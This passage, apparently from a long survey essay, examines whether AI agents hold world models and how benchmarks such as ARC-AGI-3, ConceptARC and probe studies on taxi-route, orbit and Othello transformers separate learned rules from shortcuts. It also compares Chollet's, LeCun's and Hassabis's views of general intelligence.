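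In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if its policy holds the information in some form, even if only an outside observer ever extracts it. This sense is therefore weaker than LeCun's idea of a world model, which an agent consults when it plans.

One reply is that no real agent could be such a table. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The blue-tile room has 180 combinations of state and move, and a subgoal can be any set of these, so there are already more than 10^54 subgoals. An agent of realistic size has to work out most of its answers from shared knowledge, and knowledge that works for so many goals will probably resemble the rules. This argument about real agents is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

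Some evidence also comes from agents trained without an explicit model. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) extract a model from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of how well each action will turn out. A Q-value averages over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, so the Q-values for enough different goals provide enough equations to work out those probabilities.

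Letcher and colleagues extracted a world model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm called Reacher and had trained only on goals about position. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these were nearly optimal at goals about velocity, which the original agent had never practised. The agent therefore contained the information needed for a skill it had not shown, and a test of its existing skills would have missed that information.

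Evidence from a single task is harder to interpret. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The paper makes one change at a time to a game state and records how the agent's estimate of its future reward responds. It concludes that the agent forms an implicit world model after long training. But an agent could learn that a nearby enemy is bad for its score without being able to predict where the enemy will move next.

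Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by altering the part of its network that seems to represent some fact, such as whether a gate is open. If the agent then acts as though the gate itself had changed, it is relying on that representation. An agent that relies on a model may still use it poorly. In Tycho's comparison on ARC-AGI-3, the version with by far the most accurate programs did not score highest.

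### Agents that are good at only some goals

An observer who recovers a model from an agent's choices has to assume that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if the agent falls short on some goals, an observer can construct a false model under which the same choices look competent. For example, the memoriser still walks to the bottom right corner when the tile is somewhere else. An observer who assumed this was good play would conclude that the gate opens from that corner.

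Richens and colleagues accept a version of this point. If an agent's choices consistently fit its mistaken beliefs, their method will recover the mistaken model, and an observer needs separate evidence about the real environment to detect the mistake. Their experiment doesn't contradict this, because the average error can be low even when the errors about a few rules are large.

### What if the agent can't see everything?

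Real agents rarely see the complete state of their environment. A robot's camera, for example, covers only part of a room. Cifuentes extends the theorem to such cases, and also to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that picks between the two options by coin toss always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices carry no information.

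The extension also needs fewer alternatives within each goal. In the original proof, a goal with ten attempts covers 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with two alternatives, such as succeeding several times in a row or failing several times in a row. For agents that don't choose at random, the largest error then shrinks faster as the goals get deeper.

The result for partly hidden environments is less impressive than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first step, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. It only needs to know which of the two outcomes is more likely.

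Cifuentes acknowledges this oddity. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing any of that world's rules. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since random wandering would no longer be the best strategy. No one has worked out which rules an observer could recover under these more realistic conditions.

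### Competence and how the agent gained it

Chollet's measure depends on how an agent became competent, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem applies equally whether an agent's builders supplied the rules or the agent had to discover them.

The theorem does bear on efficiency, because if an agent's choices reveal the rules, its priors and experience must have supplied at least as much information as the rules contain, however efficiently it learned. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. If the environment is too complex to model in advance, they expect that the agent will have to keep learning while it acts.

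The theorem also assumes a different kind of generality from the one ARC-AGI-3 tests. Its agent can achieve many goals in one environment it already knows, while an agent in ARC-AGI-3 faces many unfamiliar environments and pursues the goal the designers chose for each level. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 may be good evidence of world models for other reasons, but it doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. Testers could come closer to those conditions by letting an agent finish learning a game and then giving it many new multi-step goals in the same game, with only one attempt at each.

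## Whether a high score shows that the rules were learned

The theorem linking competence to models covers agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. Most benchmarks set a single kind of task, and a system can sometimes do that task well while knowing almost nothing. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of a game in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

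A high score on ARC or a test of world models doesn't prove that a system learned the rules, because a system can often reach the right answer in more than one way. For example, if nearly all of a program's moves in a game are legal, a tester who counts legal moves would conclude that the program has nearly learned the game, and could be wrong.

### A network that learned taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues studied the problem using routes through the streets of Manhattan. They generated the routes and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of directions. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without showing them a map. One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes and one from random wandering.

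All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

The researchers then compared pairs of routes. In the blue-tile room, "right, up" and "up, right" lead to the same square with the gate closed, so the same moves can follow either route. A network that has learned the rules should accept the same continuations after both, a property the researchers call compression.

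The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. "Right, left" and "four right, four left" both end at the start, but only the second opens the gate. The two states allow the same moves until the seventh, when a player could first walk through the gate, so a test that checks only the next move would miss the difference.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours |
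|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | About 100% | 5% | 24% | 0% |
| Random wandering | About 100% | 50% | 100% | 74% |

Distinction is the share of the telltale continuations that the network recognised. For the last column, the testers replaced each turn with a random legal one 75% of the time. Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

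The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Random errors alone could not explain this, because when the researchers added them to accurate routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Language models of the time showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one answer, but scored 21% on compression, which tests whether a model treats different sets of clues as equivalent when they leave the same arrangements possible.

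### A faithful map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disputed the 2024 conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the network trained on random wandering and found a largely correct map inside it. For 99.4% of intersections, the network's internal representation determined exactly which moves were legal. When they inserted the representation of one intersection and fed in a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets, and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

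The network also used this map. When the researchers changed its internal representation of its position to an intersection next to the destination, its next move was the one that led from there to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in a small internal space, so their representations overlap. On an unusual ride, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal elsewhere. Training rides typically started 9 moves from the destination, while test rides started about 32 moves from it. Strengthening the position signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

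This also changes what the compression test measures, because low compression can mean that the rest of the ride is hard. In all 146 pairs of routes that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network correctly identified the shared intersection. When they kept the routes and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 98% to 17%, though the network still correctly identified where both routes ended.

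The researchers call the map "highly faithful", which is a little generous, since it gets nearly a quarter of the streets wrong on the strictest test. But the network clearly didn't contain the tangle of streets that its routes implied. The detailed analysis covers only the best of the three networks, so the original conclusion may still hold for the other two. The failure under detours also remains a weakness, even though its cause is different.

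Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to fix such weaknesses by changing how transformers are trained. A transformer has access to every earlier step, so ordinary training does little to make it form a compact summary of the present state. Their method trains the network to predict the next step, as usual, and also to make its next internal state predictable from its present one and that step. They prove that if the network learns both kinds of prediction perfectly, its internal state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. The method also improved results on tests of world modelling, reasoning and planning.

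### Accurate orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses, without knowing the underlying law. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would learn Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

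Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a trained network extends a very small new dataset. Any such dataset fits many rules, so the network's guesses about the remaining cases reveal which rules come most naturally to it. For an environment with a limited number of states, the test works as follows:

1. The testers choose the rules they want to look for. These rules determine which state each input leads to.
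2. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
3. They train a copy of the network further on about 100 labelled inputs.
4. They ask this copy to label other inputs.
5. They repeat the process with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.
6. They check whether inputs that lead to the same state get the same label, and whether inputs that lead to different states often get different ones.

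The last step gives two scores, which the researchers rescale so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

respecting state = chance of the same label, given the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − chance of the same label, given different states

Suppose the testers apply this to the blue-tile room, and one copy of the network learns that "right, up" has the label 1. If the network tracks both squares and gates, it should also give "up, right" a 1, because both sequences lead to the same state. "Right, left" and "four right, four left" lead to different states, so their labels should match only about half the time. A network that tracks only the player's square would give them the same label every time. Both scores are necessary, because a network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on giving matching labels to sequences that lead to the same state.

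Because orbits vary continuously, the researchers used numerical labels for them and compared the network with a program that knew the true masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three left out distance. For the program given the true states, the search found the correct law all five times, so the search method itself worked.

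In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the positions of a planet and ten force values that were not identified as forces. Their predictions for the other values were mostly poor. Their training data certainly covered Newton's law, so the likely problem was recognising that it applied.

### Why the network learned ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the 2025 network's data was encoded. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't work out a force that depends on distance.

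Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. A network given 100 represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, while a network given only two represented the force almost perfectly. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all one needs to apply Newton's laws.

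The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions because it used a long record, which is less sensitive to noise. A tester who looked only at accuracy would therefore have preferred it, even though its rule was less general. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with situations unlike its training, but this is speculation.

The repair also relied on the researchers' knowledge that two positions were enough. By building this into the network, they gave it a prior in Chollet's sense. They read the force from the network's internal state and did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that the network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

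### Board positions inside a game-playing network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The paper reports that a probe, a small separate program trained on the network's internal activity, could read the board position from that activity, although the network had never been shown a board.

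A probe might find information that the network doesn't use. The researchers therefore altered the network's internal activity to represent a different board position, and its predicted moves changed to fit that position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the network's representation of the board helps cause the moves it predicts.

Probes can also miss information that the network contains. In the first study, only a complex probe could read the board well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a much simpler probe works if it classifies each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such a probe works even on a network with a single layer.

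Even if a probe can read the board from a network, the network may not have learned all the rules. The board shows only where the discs are, and the rules also cover how each possible move would change them. In the blue-tile game, a probe might correctly read "gate open" from a network that had learned only that the gate opens after four steps right. A network that keeps the board up to date in many unfamiliar games must have learned something about how moves change it, but how far that knowledge extends remains open.

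Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that networks with high scores can differ greatly in how well they have learned the rules. They compared two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both did well on tests of legal moves and on probes of the board. But when the researchers forced unexpected moves, the network trained on generated games played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games cover only a small part of what the rules allow, just as shortest routes cover only a small part of the possible routes through Manhattan.

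In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to group boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. The taxi network also gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues point out that this helps the network, because if it confuses two such intersections, its next turn will usually still be legal. A network can therefore group by legal moves and still have a detailed map.

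The inductive bias probe may also underestimate what a network has learned. Training on games did not improve either of the Othello transformer's probe scores, but it raised the transformer's accuracy at a new task, judging which player had more discs, from 75% to 96%. The network had evidently learned something useful about the board that the scores did not reflect.

### Asking for the rule behind an answer

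Language models can also state the rule they claim to have used. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked three models to do this for ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format. Each puzzle tests one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles partly because ARC itself might be too hard to be informative.

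The researchers sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle is about. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations without using that concept. An incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

| Solver | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
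| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct answers. Although o3 was slightly more accurate than people, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

Many unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours in the text version of a puzzle. For example, o3 solved one puzzle with a rule about the "largest" colour, which worked only because of how the colours were numbered. In another puzzle, about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by how thinly its colour was spread, a rule that would fail on very similar puzzles.

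The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. If every unclear human rule was unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and people might have used number patterns too if they had been given numbers.

When the models received pictures, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 answered only 29.2% of the puzzles correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often understood the puzzle but misread the grid or drew the answer wrongly.

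A model may not have used the rule it states to find its answer. Beger and colleagues found that rule and answer matched in over 90% of cases, which shows that they were consistent but not that the rule produced the answer. Separate evidence comes from replacing the puzzles' ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which lowered GPT-5.2's score from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to ARC's usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols may also just be harder to work with.

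### Ten test inputs instead of one

Another way to expose a coincidental rule is to test it on more inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test inputs each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The model may have had the right rule for some of the other 77% of puzzles. A model that knew every rule but made a mistake in one grid out of 20 would get all ten right in only 60% of puzzles. But if the model's overall accuracy of 63% reflected random mistakes spread evenly over all puzzles, it would get all ten right in about 1% of them. The actual 23% suggests that the model had reliable rules for some puzzles and partial or mistaken ones for others.

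Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations. It got all ten test inputs right in 2% of puzzles when given three demonstrations per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. Three examples often fit too many possible rules for a learner with few priors to identify the right one.

The larger models represented puzzles with similar operations, such as recolouring or moving objects, in similar ways. This suggests that the models had formed some general concepts, but the researchers have not yet tested whether the models rely on these representations. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may be more consistent.

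### Which test exposes which shortcut

These studies involve several different shortcuts, and a test that exposes one may miss another:

| Shortcut | Test that exposes it | In the blue-tile game |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a stored sequence | A new goal | Step on the tile and return to the start |
| Knowing only the usual situations | A detour | Continue after someone has moved the player |
| Mistaking a coincidence for a cause | An intervention in the environment | Cover the tile and predict what the gate will do |
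| Keeping to old expectations | A changed rule | Notice that the gate now needs two visits to the tile |
| Using a rule that happens to fit | A stated hypothesis, checked on a new case | Say what opens the gate, then predict what happens after four moves elsewhere |
| Confusing states that allow the same next moves | A longer continuation | Tell from the start whether the gate is open |

A player might think a timer opens the gate when the tile does. A new goal wouldn't expose this mistake if the new route, like the old one, crosses the tile on the fourth move, but covering the tile would. Changing a rule, as AutumnBench does in its change-detection task, shows whether the player had definite expectations, but those expectations could still rest on the wrong cause.

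Asking a language model to state its hypothesis is the easiest of these tests to run, and the easiest to pass without understanding. The model could repeat a rule from its training data and then act on a different one. Testers can guard against this by testing the model on a case where the stated rule and the likely shortcut give different results.

### When testers need to look inside

A behavioural test is enough to predict how well a system will do in situations that the testers can sample. A taxi company can reject a network that fails on most detours without inspecting it. Chollet's measure is also about behaviour, so a system that quickly learns one unfamiliar task after another deserves a high score whatever its internal workings.

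The illegal turns alone couldn't show whether the taxi network had learned the wrong streets or lost track of its position. Its main problem was keeping track of its position, but the map drawn from its routes suggested that it had learned the wrong streets. A developer who believed the map might have added more street data, while a problem with tracking position points to longer training rides or a stronger position signal.

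Claims about how a system works, such as that it plans with a world model, also require evidence from inside the system, like the results of altering Othello-GPT's internal board. Researchers need some idea of what to look for, and finding it doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since the taxi network had a good map and still made navigation errors.

Outside researchers can usually study the leading commercial systems only through their behaviour and written explanations. Vafa and colleagues could not run their full probe on such models because they could not retrain them. The model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is one of these systems, but outsiders could still find out more about what it has learned by changing the rules of a game it has finished.

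## What a fair comparison should hold fixed

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline when its harness preserved its reasoning. The model had already trained on an enormous amount of text, and the people had decades of experience. To say which is the better learner, a tester has to decide how to treat what each already knew, and the two views of intelligence imply opposite ways of doing so.

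### Chollet's three conditions

Chollet sets three conditions for comparing the intelligence of two systems. Both must be able to learn the same tasks, and both must start with similar priors. The tester must also fix a level of skill that both can reach, because efficiency means little if one learner ends up far better than the other. The more intelligent system is the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach that level.

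The third condition is a practical compromise because nobody can measure priors exactly. In principle, if two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one that started with less knowledge is more intelligent under Chollet's formula.

These conditions look different to someone who thinks that a rich world model is itself intelligence:

| Condition | On Chollet's view | If a rich world model is itself intelligence |
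|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | Necessary | Still necessary, though questions about a shared environment would also do |
| Common skill threshold | Necessary | Optional, since a tester could fix the amount of exploration and compare predictions |
| Similar priors | Necessary in practice | Dropped, because prior knowledge is part of what the test should measure |

Even supporters of the world-model view can't ignore priors altogether. If a program's builders gave it the rules of every game in a test, it would have a perfect world model from the start, but that wouldn't make it intelligent. Supporters therefore have to separate general knowledge of how things work from knowledge of the test itself.

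*ARC-AGI-3* similarly describes two kinds of overfitting that official scores should exclude. Task-specific overfitting is preparation for particular games. ARC Prize showed how easy this is by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for games of this type, such as training on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize wants its official scores to resemble the result of a person who enters the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

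This rule doesn't penalize a model for ordinary pretraining, so in practice ARC Prize gives full credit for general knowledge, as the world-model view recommends, and tries to exclude only knowledge of the test. It can refuse a harness that contains strategies for the games, but it can't check whether a company has trained its model on imitations of the games.

### Two verdicts on the same result

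Suppose two players enter an unfamiliar version of the blue-tile room. One is a veteran who has explored a hundred rooms with tiles and gates, and the other is a newcomer who has never seen one. The veteran gets out in 10 moves and the newcomer in 20. On the world-model view, the veteran is more intelligent, at least in rooms like this, because their model correctly predicted what the tile would do. On Chollet's view, the result doesn't show which player is more intelligent, because the veteran had much less to learn.

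The same applies to a pretrained model that beats people at a new game. Suppose a person starts with 60% of the information that the game requires and the model starts with 80%. If both learn equally well, the model needs half as much new information, 20% instead of 40%. A difference in priors could therefore explain a saving as large as Astra's even if Astra learned no better than a person. Chollet's formula would generally rate the model lower in this example, since less of the game was new to it. But the percentages are invented, and people may have started with more of the information than Astra did.

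The verdicts are useful for different decisions. Someone choosing a player for another room with tiles and gates should pick the veteran. If the next game will be unlike anything either player has seen, the veteran's lead is much less informative, and the choice should depend on who learns more from the same experience.

### Why pretraining is hard to account for

Chollet's formula counts only relevant information, but it is hard to predict which parts of a model's training will be relevant to a new game. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to avoid similarities to existing games. Yet Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, report that one AI agent compared a game to peg solitaire and another compared a different game to the puzzle Lights Out. Anything these models had read about either may have been relevant prior knowledge.

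The researchers had 64 people think aloud while playing the public games, and compared 144 successful playthroughs with published records of AI agents. People drew an analogy to something outside the game in 25.7% of their playthroughs. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games. The agents drew such analogies in 21.8% of their successful runs.

Liu and colleagues also looked for rules that players recognised before the rules first took effect. In one game, a person identified a green endpoint as the goal about ten actions before reaching it. People anticipated 4.0% of rules this way, while five combinations of model and harness anticipated 7.3% to 11.3%. This suggests that the agents started with at least as many useful expectations as people did.

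On average, people recognised a rule 90.8 actions after it first took effect, and the agents did so after 24.4. The comparison is rough, because people don't voice every thought, while the agents wrote many of their beliefs down. The games were also public, so some models may have encountered them in training. And a player who recognises a rule only after seeing it work may still need prior knowledge to make sense of it. The agents may have learned faster, or they may have had a better idea of what to expect.

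Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of the leading models. Even if they could, nobody knows how to calculate how much of a game's solution came from that data. People's priors are no easier to measure, since an adult brings innate knowledge, schooling and perhaps years of video games. Testers can avoid the problem by using only networks that start from random weights, but this excludes every pretrained model and every adult.

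For games, Chollet suggested training a system on one game and then measuring how much experience it needs to master altered versions that its developers haven't seen. An AI trained on 16 of the characters in Dota 2, for instance, would have to learn to play new ones. This controls what the system practises just before the test, but a pretrained model would still have whatever it had learned about Dota 2 from its training text.

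### A video game without familiar cues

Researchers can make some of what people know useless, even though they can't remove it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) by redrawing a simple game. The player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and reach a door, while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Nobody told the participants the goal. The versions in the table differed only in appearance, and a separate group of 120 people played each one.

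| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Platforms and ladders disguised by the background | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
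| All these kinds of cue hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 people reached the key first. With all these cues hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. If the 20-minute average covers only those who finished, it understates how hard the game had become.

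Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. This ranking is uncertain because some versions build on others, and the effects of the individual changes are too similar to show a clear order. Replacing objects with blocks added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added another 3.4. Disguising the platforms and ladders added 2.9 minutes, and making them all look different added another 2.9.

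To check whether the new pictures were simply harder to process, the researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent with almost no prior knowledge of the world on redrawn versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising platforms made no significant difference to its performance. The exception was making similar things look different, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to an assumption built into its type of network. The results support their explanation that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew.

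These cues explain only part of people's advantage over that agent. In the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million. Even if people had slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the hardest version of the main game, they would still have been roughly a hundred times as efficient as the agent. Some of the remaining advantage may come from other priors, such as knowing about gravity and what the arrow keys do. When the researchers reversed the keys or turned gravity sideways, people's average time for the main game rose to about three minutes.

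Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, the screen showed a robot, a princess and an empty area with hidden rewards. All 30 participants assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the participants did.

### What a human baseline measures

ARC Prize says that people and AI systems received identical information in its tests of ARC-AGI-3 and "Neither had an informational advantage." This is true of the instructions, but both also brought prior knowledge. The games avoid familiar symbols but keep distinct objects, consistent appearances and intuitive physics, all of which helped Dubey's players. A human baseline therefore depends on how well a game's appearance suits people, as well as on how hard its rules are to learn.

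Because the benchmark squares efficiency, a change in the human baseline can greatly change an AI's score. Suppose people need 20 actions to finish a level and an AI needs 40, which earns it 25%. If the designers redraw the level so that people need 40 actions and the AI still needs 40, its score rises to 100%, although it has learned no more efficiently than before.

Changing the format can have a similar effect. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, but it completed every level of all five text games, and people no longer had an advantage in efficiency. The conversion couldn't preserve the games exactly because some of their logic is spatial, and short strings take up much less of a model's memory than grids. The result suggests that much of the original gap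 came from the format, though it doesn't separate the effects of vision, memory and easier puzzles.

The testing procedure may also have helped people. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. Each game was new to them, but by the second game they knew the format and had seen how such games tend to work. A model using the standard harness can carry notes from one level to the next, but not from one game to another.

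A comparison also has to specify which people it uses. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The human scores for the first two ARC benchmarks differ in which humans they measure. The 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score, as *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 combines the successes of many people. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles take people about ten times as long as ARC-AGI-1's, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, but ARC-AGI-2 would look slightly easier to anyone who read the two scores as the same measure.

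The same paper claims that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject, while human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". Dubey's experiment suggests this contrast is too sharp. People easily worked out an unfamiliar game when its objects looked familiar, but did much worse at the same game without those cues.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Chollet takes human tasks as the reference for intelligence, even though he accepts that human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four. They also can't easily multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Chollet adds that machines could have a broader scope than people or learn more efficiently within the same one.

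LeCun starts from the same premise but rejects the standard. In the podcast interview reported by The Decoder, he said that general intelligence doesn't exist and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't keep enough possible moves in memory.

Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the human brain is general in the sense that its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess, since people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

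Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. When comparing learners, this is the better argument, because we can't predict how much a system will learn in 50 actions from what it could learn with unlimited resources. Two systems could be equally general in Hassabis's sense but differ enormously in how efficiently they learn.

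Hassabis's point about inventing chess is harder to dismiss. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 make players discover a goal, but the designers have already chosen it, so these tests don't show whether a system could think of a new activity worth learning.

ARC-AGI-3 includes only games that people can finish. It can therefore show that an AI has caught up with people on such games, but it can't measure an AI's skill at games that no human can finish.

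### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for AI research, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system with it could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills.

They argue that a good definition has to be achievable, consistent and measurable. They think Legg and Hutter's definition isn't achievable because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They think Chollet's is inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Their objection to Chollet is mainly to the word "general", which his formula doesn't need.

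The proposal brings LeCun much closer to Chollet, because both would now test a system by giving it new tasks and seeing how readily it learns them. The paper presents world models only as a means to this end, and it also recommends learning general knowledge from unlabelled data.

The main remaining disagreement is about priors. Goldfeder and colleagues don't lower a system's score for what it already knows, and they recommend general knowledge because it speeds up adaptation. If a pretrained model learns a game in half as many actions as a person, they can credit it with adapting faster. Chollet would first want to know how much of the game the model had already learned in training.

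"Speed" is also ambiguous. The paper mentions adaptation time and learning under realistic resource limits, but it doesn't specify whether to count hours, examples or actions. Suppose a program masters a game in an hour by playing it a million times in simulation, while a person needs an afternoon and 20 attempts. The program takes less time, but the person is far more efficient in Chollet's sense.

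Chollet averages over a range of tasks, while Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists. They argue that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, because a system with limited resources will do better if it concentrates on one kind of task, although they acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help. The robot tests described earlier give this argument mixed support, since general language models beat specialised systems at some tasks and trailed them at others.

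The paper is less independent of human standards than it suggests. It rejects human performance as a benchmark, yet a tester must know how well people do a task to tell whether a system exceeds them. It limits tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility" but leaves that term undefined, on the grounds that the definition hardly affects the argument. The definition would matter a great deal to anyone building a benchmark, because it determines which tasks to include. Chollet's formula has the same gap, since the evaluator decides how much each task is worth.

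### Whether puzzles measure more than skill at puzzles

Even a fair comparison on ARC might show only who is better at ARC. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model's success impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence, and expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models and was pleased to see Astra build them, but he thinks the key question is how robust that ability is.

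ARC Prize replies that its games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. This argument alone isn't enough, because Newell made a similar one about chess and it failed. ARC Prize also needs evidence that systems which do well on its benchmarks do well elsewhere.

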